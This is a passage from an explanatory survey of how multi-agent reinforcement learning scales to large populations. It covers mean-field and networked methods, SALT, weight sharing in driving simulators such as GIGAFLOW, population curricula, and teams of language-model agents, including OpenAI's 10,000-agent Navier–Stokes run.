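Li and colleagues tested it on Gaussian Squeeze, MAgent battles and the Ising model from physics, in which agents earn points for pointing the same way as their neighbours. The table shows results for 1,000 agents, using recordings of half-trained policies. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

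| Method | Ising model | Battle | Gaussian Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-Field Diffuser | 87.9 | 75.8 | 83.5 |
| Earlier mean-field diffusion method, adapted | 84.6 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
| Offline mean-field Q-learning | 83.5 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| One diffusion model for the joint trajectory | 58.7 | 37.6 | 49.2 |

With 10,000 agents, Mean-Field Diffuser scored highest in 11 of 12 combinations of task and dataset, and the joint diffusion model's score fell below 20. When Li and colleagues removed the interaction between trajectories, scores with 1,000 agents fell by 25 points on average, so these tasks require agents to take account of each other.

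However, the recordings came from policies already trained with mean-field Q-learning. Those policies had learned while the other agents were changing, whereas the diffusion model learned from fixed data. Even with recordings of the expert, it scored only 84 to 94 with 1,000 agents, so it did not surpass the policies it learned from. Its advantage over other offline methods was largest when the recordings were poor.

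Longer plans also weaken the guarantee. Li and colleagues' bound on the mean-field error is of order H²/√N, where H is the length of the plan and N is the number of agents, so planning ten times as far ahead with the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as many agents. The bound avoids the exponential growth that Yardim and colleagues found because Li and colleagues assume that small differences do not multiply much over a plan. The measurements on these three tasks supported that assumption.

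### Influence that fades with distance

City-wide averages are less useful for traffic signals, because a junction's queue depends on the particular junctions next to it. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies agents in such a network. Each agent's next state depends on its own action and its direct neighbours' states, and the team's reward is the average of the individual rewards.

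Their method relies on a property called exponential decay. Let Qᵢ be agent i's own expected return, and let "near" stand for the states and actions of every agent within κ links of it. For any two possibilities, "far" and "far′", for all the other agents,

|Qᵢ(near, far) − Qᵢ(near, far′)| ≤ cρ^(κ+1),

where ρ is below 1. The effect of distant agents therefore shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each extra link.

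Discounting alone guarantees this. Influence travels one link per step, so an agent κ + 1 links away cannot affect agent i's reward for at least κ + 1 steps. Discounting multiplies rewards that far ahead by γ^(κ+1) or less. The property therefore always holds with ρ = γ and c equal to the highest possible return.

Each agent can then use a truncated critic, which ignores everyone more than κ links away:

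1. The agents act for one episode. After each step, agent i updates its estimate for the current states and actions in its neighbourhood, as if nobody else existed.
2. After the episode, agent i adds up the estimates of all agents within κ links, including its own.
3. It uses this sum in its policy gradient in place of the whole team's return.

On a square grid of junctions, a critic covers 5 junctions at κ = 1, 13 at κ = 2 and 25 at κ = 3. If each junction has two states and two actions, the critic's table needs 1,024 entries at κ = 1, about 67 million at κ = 2 and about 10¹⁵ at κ = 3. These numbers are the same whether the city has 100 junctions or 100,000. Qu and colleagues proved that the agents approach a point where small changes to their policies bring little improvement, though better policies may exist.

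Discounting alone gives a weak guarantee. At γ = 0.99, a critic must include junctions up to about 458 links away to guarantee an error of at most 1% of the highest possible return. No two junctions in a 100 × 100 grid are more than 198 links apart, so each critic would have to cover the whole city.

Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, obtained a more useful figure by measuring how strongly agents affect each other. A change in agent i's state can affect agent j's next state directly, or indirectly by making some agent k act differently. For each pair of agents, they add the two effects and enter the sum in a matrix. If the matrix's spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is 0.5, about seven links are enough. On a grid, the area within seven links still contains 113 junctions, so the critic would need a neural network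 instead of a table.

The result depends on the agents' policies as well as the environment. If agents react less sharply to changes in what they observe, disturbances fade sooner. Designers can achieve this by making policies more random, but the agents then choose their best actions less often.

Without discounting, an agent's influence on others is not guaranteed to fade with distance. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) extends the truncated critic to long-run average rewards, but its guarantee requires interactions between agents to be weak enough. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* relies on the same property. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2020) allows links to be random and to join distant agents. The speed of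 learning then depends on how fast information spreads.

Dense networks are harder still, because the number of agents can grow faster with distance than each agent's influence shrinks. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) has to assume that influence shrinks faster in these networks.

The theory covers networks of any size, but experiments have been much smaller. The nearest-neighbour critics in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* trained faster than MADDPG's as the number of agents grew, and the gap widened beyond 45 agents. But the paper compares rewards for only three to nine agents. On a task where agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks, agents with two-neighbour critics did as well as MADDPG's or better. Their lead was largest with five agents and then shrank. The researchers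 expect MADDPG to overtake them eventually, as the information their critics leave out becomes more important.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) lists the number of agents in the largest experiment for each of four other networked methods. The average-reward version of the truncated critic was tested with up to 25 agents, and the largest experiment across the four methods had 123.

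Traffic signals fit the locality assumption well, as long as queues rarely spill back across many junctions. The assumption fails in a stock market, where every order can move a price that all traders pay, making each trader a neighbour of every other. A mean-field method would be a better choice there.

### SALT learns for one agent and assigns targets

Some tasks need even less coordination. Suppose a delivery company must decide which van collects each parcel and what route each van takes. If the vans do not get in each other's way, the company can plan each route separately and only needs to consider the whole fleet when assigning parcels.

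Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) built a method called SALT on this idea in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. SALT learns a single policy, shared by all agents, that takes an agent's state and a target as inputs. It also learns to estimate the cost of reaching that target.

SALT assigns the targets by optimal transport, the mathematical problem of matching one distribution to another while minimizing a total such as distance or travel time. With N agents and N targets, this means choosing the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total. Suppose van A needs 4 minutes to reach parcel 1 and 6 to reach parcel 2, while van B needs 5 and 12. Sending van A to parcel 1 because it is closer leaves van B with parcel 2, for a total of 16 minutes. Swapping the two assignments reduces the total to 11.

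Training and use proceed as follows:

1. At the start of each training episode, SALT assigns targets using its current cost estimates. In some episodes it assigns them at random, so that the policy practises many combinations of starting point and target.
2. The agents keep their targets for the whole episode, and any standard single-agent algorithm updates the shared policy and cost estimates from all their trajectories.
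3. In use, SALT can recalculate the assignment at every step, and each agent then takes one step towards its current target.

The main theorem shows that the team's lowest possible expected cost is no higher than the cost of the best assignment in this simpler problem, where each pairing's cost is the expected cost for one agent acting alone. The proof also constructs a policy whose cost stays within this limit.

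If movements are perfectly predictable, the two costs are equal. With random delays, the team might do better than the limit because it can adapt. For example, if van A gets stuck at a red light, van B might take over its parcel. The difference between the costs is at most a sum over the remaining steps, in which each term is the randomness of one agent's movement times the sensitivity of its future cost to its position. This sum does not grow with the number of agents.

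Pezzetti and colleagues first tested SALT with seven agents on an 11 × 30 grid, where random errors sometimes changed the agents' moves. They combined SALT with four single-agent algorithms and compared these versions with six multi-agent methods, including MAPPO, QMIX and mean-field Q-learning. SALT reduced average travel times by 23% to 61%. The four versions performed similarly, so the gain probably came from the separation rather than a particular learning algorithm.

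They then increased the number of agents from 2 to 128, enlarging the grid to keep the density of targets about the same. SALT with PPO achieved a 99% success rate at reaching targets with 128 agents. With eight agents, MAPPO did not reach 70% within two billion interactions with the environment. Where both methods reached the same success rate, SALT needed up to 480 times fewer interactions.

MAPPO has done well with 27 units in StarCraft, so its failure here is better evidence about this task than about teams of eight in general. Eight agents can take one target each in 40,320 ways, and MAPPO had to learn to choose among these by trial and error. SALT computed the assignment with an exact algorithm, and its learning problem does not depend on N. The algorithm's running time still grows with N³, so a fleet of 10,000 would probably need an approximate version.

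The last test used a simulation of southern Manhattan with 2,087 intersections, traffic lights and random congestion. Pezzetti and colleagues trained SALT with 20 vehicles and ran it with 1 to 100, without retraining. They compared it with a rule that assigned vehicles once and sent them along the shortest routes, ignoring lights and congestion. The median reduction in travel time was 14.8% with one vehicle and 21.3% with 100. A single vehicle has no others to coordinate with, so much of the gain must come from better driving decisions. The researchers didn't include a multi-agent baseline because they considered those methods too computationally demanding for a map of this size.

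SALT suits delivery vans on roads wide enough that they do not delay each other, but not robots in a crowded warehouse, because the theorem excludes collisions and strong interactions. In the League of Robot Runners problem with 800 robots and 819 free cells, most of the difficulty comes from those interactions. Pezzetti and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss when interactions are weak. The limit rises with how much the interactions change an agent's next state and costs.

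### Coordinating 1,000 agents through a shared price

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' method also trains agents separately, but its agents share a limited resource instead of a set of targets. In their main example, buildings control their own electricity use, and total use must stay within the grid's capacity on average.

These methods assume that each agent acts only on its own local state, that its actions do not affect other agents' states, and that the total reward and total resource use are sums over the agents. The capacity limit on total resource use is then the only connection between the agents.

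The agents coordinate through a number λ that works like a price for the resource. Each agent tries to maximise

V₀ + λ(c/N − V₁),

where V₀ is its average reward, V₁ is its average use of the resource and c is the total limit. When λ is high, using the resource costs more, so the agent uses less. Each agent trains alone with λ as an extra input, so it learns how to behave at different prices. Once the system is running, agents adjust λ according to resource use and exchange values with their neighbours until they roughly agree.

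In the experiments without this exchange, the trained policies kept the buildings within capacity only by postponing their electricity use indefinitely. With the exchange, the same policies kept the buildings within capacity and met demand, at a cost within 0.2% of a central controller's. The method ran with up to 1,000 agents, and the computation it needed grew in proportion to N.

Charging electric cars overnight fits these assumptions, since one car's battery level does not depend on how fast another car charges. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues point out that traffic congestion violates them, because each vehicle affects the others' travel times. The method also allows brief overloads as long as average use stays within the limit, so it would not protect a cable that fails the first time it is overloaded.

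### A solution or an easier problem?

Sceptics can argue that these methods avoid the hard problem. SALT learns to control one vehicle and leaves coordination to an assignment algorithm. The buildings train alone, much like agents in separate single-agent problems, so they never face teammates whose policies are changing or a shared reward that hides their own contributions. The hardness results for general games still hold, and Amaya-Corredor and colleagues accept that their assumptions exclude many classic tasks, such as multi-robot coordination and competitive games.

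Real populations, however, usually have a good deal of structure. A city with 100,000 drivers has about five billion pairs of drivers, but no road network makes each pair interact in its own way. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that their problem is still a multi-agent one because the agents cannot meet the shared limit without coordinating. Small teams have also relied on favourable structure. OpenAI Five's heroes had nearly identical observations, and its designers made the rewards zero-sum.

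These methods close much of the gap on tasks that meet their assumptions. SALT handled 128 agents on a task where MAPPO failed with eight, and a delivery company can use such a method even if it doesn't solve the general learning problem. But the results are only weak evidence that reinforcement learning can train large teams whose members depend closely on each other. Choe's pathfinding policy is better evidence because its 10,000 robots block each other, although they are interchangeable and share one network.

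To learn how quickly these methods fail as their assumptions become less accurate, researchers could let SALT's vehicles block each other on a growing share of roads and record the share at which a method that learns jointly outperforms SALT. SALT's bound for weak interactions suggests a gradual decline, but in the left-right game that Yardim and colleagues constructed, a 1% imbalance made the mean-field solution unreliable within a few steps.

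## Simulation cost and one shared policy for many copies

Training one network for all agents kept computation down in both Choe's pathfinding policy and descent-guided policy gradient. How far this approach scales depends on which parts of the computation grow with the number of agents, N, and how quickly.

### What each extra agent costs

A simulator has to move every agent at every step, so its work grows at least in proportion to the number of agents. Interactions between agents can make it grow faster. If a driving simulator checks every pair of cars for collisions, it makes 45 checks per step for ten cars, 11,175 for 150 and almost 500,000 for 1,000.

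Simulating what agents sense can also take a lot of computation. *Training artificial electric fish in under a minute* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a simulation in which fish, typically four at a time, sense electric fields. Each fish has 72 sensors, and for every sensor the program adds up the effects of all the charges in the tank. Doubling the number of fish doubles both the sensors and the charges, so the work increases about fourfold. Sensing took almost all the simulator's time.

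The input of a central critic also grows with the number of agents. If each agent's observation contains 100 numbers, the critic's input contains 1,000 numbers for ten agents and 100,000 for 1,000 agents. If the critic's first layer has 256 units, that layer has 256,000 weights for ten agents and 25.6 million for 1,000 agents. In several standard environments, each agent's observation also gets longer as the team grows, so the critic's input grows faster than the number of agents.

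Attention, the mechanism behind most language models, lets a network with a fixed number of weights handle any number of agents. But it scores how relevant each agent is to every agent, including itself, so N agents require N² scores. That is 100 scores for ten agents and about a million for 1,024. At four bytes per score, a batch of 1,000 states with 1,024 agents needs about 4.2 gigabytes for one set of scores, and networks usually compute several sets.

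### Faster simulators

Many older simulators run on ordinary processors while the network trains on a GPU, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data. Google's JAX library lets researchers run thousands of copies of a game on the same chip as the learning algorithm. JaxMARL, released in 2023, provides popular multi-agent environments in JAX, including SMAX, a simplified version of StarCraft battles that runs without the game itself. The JaxMARL paper reports that a single training run was about 14 times faster than with existing software. The speed-up reached 12,500 times when many runs were trained at once, which helps researchers repeat experiments more than it helps them enlarge a population.

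GPUDrive, released in 2024, is a driving simulator that runs on a GPU at more than a million steps per second. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) used it to train one policy that controls up to 64 road users in each scenario.

Careful programming can have a similar effect. The original fish simulation, written in Python, took six to nine hours to train for five million steps. Cornelisse and a colleague rewrote it in C, a faster language. Their first version trained at about 40,000 steps per second, which cut the time to about two minutes, and they eventually reached a million steps per second.

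Once the simulator is fast, the network can become the bottleneck. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that self-play from camera images was still impractical because running and updating a large network took too much compute. It used a form of imitation learning instead.

Faster simulation also doesn't reduce how much experience agents need. With a shared reward, the batch may have to grow in proportion to the number of agents, N, and each simulation step takes about N times as much computation. Total computation then grows with N², so a simulator 100 times faster can support only ten times as many agents.

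### Sable and Oryx use less memory

The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) uses attention between all agents and chooses their actions one after another, so each choice can depend on the earlier ones. *Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) replaced MAT's attention with retention, a more efficient mechanism.

In both mechanisms, the network computes three lists of numbers for each agent: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between agents i and j is qᵢ·kⱼ. Attention rescales each agent's scores so that they add up to 1, which means it has to compute them all. Retention skips this step, so the result for agent i can be rearranged:

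(qᵢ·k₁)v₁ + … + (qᵢ·k_N)v_N = qᵢ(k₁ᵀv₁ + … + k_Nᵀv_N).

The sum in brackets is the same for every agent, so the network computes it only once. Suppose there are two agents, with keys of 1 and 3 and values of 2 and 1. The sum is 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5, and an agent with a query of 2 gets 10, the same as if it had used the two scores separately. If keys and values each contain 64 numbers, the sum is a table of 4,096 numbers, whether there are ten agents or 1,000. The network still has to store each agent's own data, so memory grows, but only in proportion to N. Sable also carries the sum over from one time step to the next, shrinking it each time, which gives the agents a memory of earlier observations.

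Sable did best on 34 of 45 tasks from six standard environments. To test larger teams, the researchers built Neom, a simple environment in which agents must reproduce a repeating pattern of numbers, such as 1, 0, 1, 0. Each agent observes whether its own position is correct, and all agents share a reward that depends on how closely the team matches the pattern.

With 1,024 agents, MAT needed more than the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory. IPPO needed little memory, but its rewards started high and then fell during training. Sable's performance stayed stable, with about 40% to 50% of agents in the right place.

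Sable therefore solved the memory problem better than the learning problem. Agents in Neom don't get in each other's way, and the task would probably be easy if each received its own reward. To handle 1,024 agents, Sable processed them in groups of 32, so its encoder could not fully combine their observations. It also used only one time step at a time, even though its advantage over MAT in the researchers' tests on small teams came from its memory of earlier steps. Sable is a central controller that reads every agent's observations during execution, so its results don't show that 1,024 agents can act on their own.

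*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) replaced attention with another network, Mamba, whose cost also grows linearly with N, and matched MAT's performance on standard benchmarks.

In *Oryx*, Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025) adapted Sable to learn from recorded data. They tested it with up to 50 agents in Connector, a grid game in which each agent leaves an impassable trail on the way to its target. The grid size was fixed, so adding agents made it harder for them to avoid blocking each other. With few agents, Oryx was only slightly better than MAICQ, an older method. From about 23 agents, it scored close to Sable, which had produced the recordings, while MAICQ reached only about 25% of Sable's score. This shows that agents can learn coordination from recordings in groups this large, but not that they can outperform the system that was recorded.

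### GIGAFLOW trains one driver on 1.6 billion kilometres

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) is the strongest counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning fails in large populations. It describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share the roads of a small town. One policy network with six million weights controls them all.

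The simulator ran 38,400 of these worlds at once on eight GPUs. In under ten days, the policy learned from more than a trillion agent steps, equivalent to 1.6 billion kilometres or 9,500 years of driving. At the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, this cost under $8,000. To save computing time, the system checked for collisions only between nearby vehicles and skipped up to 80% of training samples in which the action was about as good as expected.

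Each agent travels to randomly chosen destinations and earns its own reward for reaching them. It loses reward for collisions, poor lane position, harsh movements and running red lights. It observes the roads around it and the positions and speeds of at most 20 other agents within 200 metres, but not their destinations. All the agents share weights and train with PPO, so the method is close to IPPO.

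Training against identical copies could produce drivers that can handle only copies of themselves. The researchers reduced this risk by randomising the vehicles' sizes and handling, and the weights on each part of each agent's reward. Each agent's network receives its own settings as inputs, but other agents can observe only the vehicle's size. A driver might therefore meet a cautious lorry or a car that ignores red lights, and has to predict the other vehicle's behaviour from its movements.

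To test coordination, the researchers blocked all but one lane of a road and had copies of the policy control every car. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars from the far lane sometimes merged. After 100 billion, all the cars got through reliably. A harder test, in which three streams of traffic merged without signals, took a trillion steps.

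The policy also beat the best specialised systems on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on them or on human driving. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. According to the researchers' own review, it could have avoided only five of the Waymax collisions. In most of the others, the benchmark's cars drove into it or the scenario began with a collision.

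In long simulations where the policy controlled all the traffic, agents averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison is loose. The researchers set every simulated driver to prioritise safety and reduced the random errors in how vehicles moved.

Other researchers have not yet matched these results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce them with a different simulator, PufferDrive. The resulting policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW's, but the researchers also made major changes to the training process, so this is only weak evidence against the original result.

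### Why driving suits a shared policy

Driving avoids several of the problems that make large teams hard to train. Each driver has its own reward, so the actions of 149 others do not hide the effect of its own. Drivers interact mostly with others nearby. Traffic rules also settle many choices in advance, and GIGAFLOW built some of them into the reward, so drivers didn't have to agree by trial and error on which side of the road to use.

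Training in GIGAFLOW was still non-stationary, because every driver changed whenever the shared network did. GIGAFLOW's success shows that non-stationarity need not prevent learning when rewards are individual and experience is plentiful. But it doesn't show whether 150 agents can learn from one team reward, or do a task that fails unless every agent contributes.

The three outside benchmarks test the quality of one driver more than the behavior of large populations, because the policy controlled a single car and the benchmark ran the other vehicles. The merging tests and the long simulations are better evidence of coordination, but even in those, each agent responded to at most 20 others at a time. The millions of agents that trained in parallel were mostly in separate worlds.

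Human drivers follow unwritten conventions as well as traffic rules. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It uses a model of human driving to guide the self-play drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data.

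### One policy in 100 real cars

GIGAFLOW's policy has been tested only in simulation, but researchers have put copies of a much simpler policy on a real road. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities and other partners sent 100 specially equipped cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. They wanted to reduce stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver brakes and each driver behind brakes a little harder than the one ahead.

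The researchers trained the policy as a single agent. In the simulator, one controlled car followed a car replaying a recorded journey on the same highway, with simulated human drivers behind. The policy observed its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Its reward favoured smooth, energy-efficient driving and a gap that was safe but not so large that it invited other cars to cut in. The researchers then installed copies of the policy in the test cars, which adjusted their speed without communicating with each other.

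The researchers estimated that traffic near the controlled cars used about 15% to 20% less energy. This figure is uncertain because they calculated it from vehicle movements in roadside video and an energy model, without measuring fuel consumption. Traffic also varies by place and time, and the test did not randomly assign drivers to travel behind controlled cars.

The trial is encouraging evidence that a policy trained alone can be useful in many cars at once. It provides little evidence about multi-agent learning, since the 100 cars did not learn together.

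### Starting with a small group

Researchers can build up to a large population by training a few agents first and adding more as those agents improve. *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Long, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) did this with separate policy weights for each agent. Its largest game had 40 learners, with 24 sheep looking for grass and 16 wolves hunting the sheep.

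The simplest version trains a small group, copies every agent to double the group, and continues training. But the best small group may be a poor starting point for a large one. Suppose three robots collect parcels, and each goes to the nearest parcel. This works well because they rarely get in each other's way. With 24 robots, several may go to the same parcel. A group that had learned to spread out would adapt more easily, even if it had been slightly slower with three robots.

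Long and colleagues therefore trained several groups in parallel:

1. They trained two or three separate groups at the smallest size.
2. They doubled the population by combining groups, including combining a group with a copy of itself.
3. They trained each combination at the new size.
4. They kept the combinations that performed best after this training, then repeated the process from step 2.

Selection therefore favoured agents that adapted well to a larger population. In the sheep game, which began with three sheep and two wolves, simple doubling was no better than training from scratch with six sheep and four wolves, but it had a growing advantage at larger populations. At the largest size, sheep from the full method earned ten times as much reward as the best sheep trained without a curriculum. This comparison may favour the full method, because all the sheep faced wolves trained with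 it. But the method also did best in a cooperative game with 24 agents and no opponents.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *From Few to More*, developed a similar method called DyMA-CL. In StarCraft II, it began training with five units on each side, then moved to ten and then 15. Independent Q-learners trained from scratch at the largest size never won, even with the same total training time. Of the three ways the paper compared to transfer knowledge to larger groups, reloading the smaller group's network worked best.

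They also trained armies in MAgent, adding ten agents per side at each stage until each side had 50. The table shows the average number of enemies killed, out of 50, for four algorithms that used the same network design.

| Algorithm | With curriculum | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 50.0 | 31.8 |
| A2C | 47.7 | 36.4 |
| PPO | 22.8 | 4.2 |
| ACER | 9.1 | 4.2 |

The curriculum helped every algorithm, but the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much. Both curriculum methods stopped at 100 agents or fewer, so neither shows that doubling the number of agents would keep working up to 1,000.

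Another approach is to train on several group sizes at once. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues trained Oryx and two versions of Sable on recordings of varied tasks with different numbers of agents (*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). On tasks not included in training, these models scored 3.2 times as high on average as models trained on one task. Adding more recordings of the same tasks helped much less. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as map layout, so the gain did not come only from varying the number of agents.

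### What shared weights cost

Sharing weights lets agents pool their experience. If 150 separate networks had divided GIGAFLOW's trillion steps equally, each would have learned from about 6.7 billion. Even after ten billion steps, the shared policy couldn't merge reliably.

The drawback is that identical networks must use the same action probabilities when they receive the same input. Suppose two robots see the same thing and have to go through different doors. If each goes left with probability p, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. With separate policies, one could always go left and the other always right. Kuba, Chen and colleagues extend this example to N agents split into two fixed halves, where everyone in one half must choose one action and everyone in the other half must choose the opposite. The best shared policy then succeeds with probability 2/2^N, or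 about 0.2% with ten agents.

Giving each agent an ID number or a description of its role removes this limit, but the same weights then have to store the behaviour for every role, and an update that helps one agent may make another worse. GIGAFLOW handles lorries and cyclists this way, but they all have much the same task, which is to reach a destination safely. *TerraZero* (2026) describes its agents' movement as homogeneous, even though their size and handling vary randomly. The tasks of a goalkeeper and a striker have less in common, and TiZero uses a script to control the goalkeeper.

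Agents can also avoid making the same choice by choosing their actions in turn, as they do in Oryx. In one test, two agents had to pick different colours and then walk to matching targets without blocking each other. Oryx succeeded in 94% to 99% of attempts, but a version that could not choose actions in sequence never succeeded. However, later agents need to know what earlier ones chose, which requires communication or a central controller.

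A compromise is to share weights only among agents with similar abilities and goals, as Christianos and colleagues proposed in 2021. If 1,000 agents have ten equally common roles, each of ten networks can learn from the experience of 100 agents. If every agent needs to behave differently, each must learn mostly from its own experience.

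## Teams of language-model agents

Most agents in language-model teams are copies of one trained model with the same weights, not separate learners. Once a company has trained a model, it can start thousands of copies, give each one tools such as a web browser, and let them message each other. The copies already share a language and can take on a role by reading a description of it, so they skip much of what StarCraft agents have to learn from scratch. In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on a single problem, whereas two prominent experiments that trained agents jointly used at most nine per team.

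### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether smooth motion can break down. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, by showing that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents took about 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could check.

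OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how the company organised the work. All the agents used the same internal model and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups, and agents could send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that the equations always behave well, while others tried to prove that they can break down. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once.

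OpenAI's researchers did part of the coordinating. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers took this as a good sign, so they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the earlier result. Later, the researchers used the coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and passed these on in new prompts.

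The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. That is about one message per 48,000 tokens, which suggests that the agents spent most of their effort on their own reasoning. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

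OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained the model to work in teams. It described no shared team reward and did not explain how the agents divided the work. The company switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run, but it has not linked that training to teamwork. It also reported no run with fewer agents or without messages, so outsiders cannot tell how much the group's size contributed. The earlier result came from a group about a hundredth of the size, so the model's own ability probably mattered a great deal.

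### Searching and pooling information

Extra agents help much more with some tasks than with others. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) uses simple formulas to compare two extreme cases.

In a parallel search, any agent can succeed alone. If each has probability p of finding the answer, and their attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of N agents finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

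This rises with N even if the agents never communicate. Looking for a proof is partly a search of this kind, because the team needs only one proof and a computer can check it.

In the other case, each agent holds a piece of information that the team needs, so some agent has to collect all the pieces. Let q be the probability that one transfer works, meaning that the sender sends the information and the recipient reads it and records it correctly. A particular agent then collects all N − 1 missing pieces with probability q^(N−1). Any of the N agents might be the one that succeeds, so the team's chance is at most

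min(1, N × q^(N−1)).

The table uses p = 0.05 and q = 0.9.

| Agents | Search: at least one succeeds | Pooling: one chosen agent collects everything | Pooling: upper limit for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 73% | 100% |
| 16 | 56% | 21% | 100% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.6% | 29% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.003% | 0.3% |

The upper limit has no effect with 34 agents or fewer, because N × q^(N−1) is then above 1. With 100 agents, the limit is about 0.3%. The team's real chance lies between the last two columns, and is usually below the limit because the agents' failures overlap. If one agent never sends its piece, none of the others can finish.

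Both formulas rest on assumptions that can fail in large teams. The search formula assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not. If every agent can solve the same half of a set of problems and none can solve the other half, p is 50% on average, but extra agents add nothing. The other formula treats q as fixed, but q can be improved. If agents sent everything twice and the two attempts failed independently, q would rise from 0.9 to 0.99, and one chosen agent would collect all 100 pieces 37% of the time.

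Repeating messages, though, quickly increases the amount agents have to read as the group grows. When every agent sends one message to all the others, four agents receive 12 messages in total and 16 agents receive 240. With 10,000 agents, the total is almost 100 million. At 100 tokens per message, each agent would have to read about a million tokens. If OpenAI's largest group sent all 2.7 million messages, that was about 270 per agent, so few of them can have gone to everyone.

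### Adding agents without training them

Developers usually create language-model teams by writing prompts, without training the agents together. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how such teams perform as they grow from one agent to eight. The agents were copies of one model with different personalities and areas of expertise. They took turns speaking for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far, and then the first agent wrote the answer.

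With small models of 7 or 8 billion weights, adding agents made the answers worse. With models of 70 or 72 billion, accuracy typically rose to a peak and then fell. In one test on abstract algebra, the larger Qwen2.5 model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers padded the conversations to the same length, so longer input does not explain the fall. They attribute the fall to coordination problems, such as repeated information and conflicting reasoning.

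These percentages match a sample of only 51 answers, from 17 questions asked three times each, so the drop from four agents to eight is a difference of four answers. The same study found a larger and more convincing drop on logical reasoning, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model lost 27 percentage points between one agent and eight.

The two model families also date from 2024 and are far weaker than those companies were using in late 2026, so the best team size may have changed. How the agents communicate also matters. Li and colleagues cite MacNet, a system in which agents pass their work through a network and each reads only what reaches it locally. MacNet's performance rose along an S-shaped curve as it grew to hundreds or thousands of agents. The peak at four agents may therefore be due as much to every agent reading the whole discussion as to the number of agents.

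Stronger models do not always coordinate better. *GRPO Does Not Close the Multi-Agent Coordination Gap* (2026) tested seven models on the dining philosophers problem, in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and wait for the one on their right, nobody eats. Four leading closed models had average rewards between 0.45 and 0.87, while Mistral-Small, an open model with only 24 billion weights, scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Another open model, Qwen3-14B, scored between 0.13 and 0.35.

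The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on the task itself with GRPO, but it did not close the gap. GRPO is a standard algorithm for language models that compares several attempts at the same problem. Other developers have had more success by training only one member of the team or by changing what GRPO compares.

### Training only the coordinator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. One agent, the orchestrator, receives the task and decides whether to split it up. It can create sub-agents, give each a job and combine their results. When the team is trained, reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are copies of fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator receives their answers as observations, much like the results of a web search. Moonshot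 AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this to a football team in which only the coach improves.

Moonshot's researchers give two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. First, credit assignment is difficult, because a final answer can be right even though one sub-agent made a mistake, or wrong even though most of them did well. Second, training the whole team at once is unstable, whereas frozen sub-agents keep the same skills while the orchestrator learns to use them.

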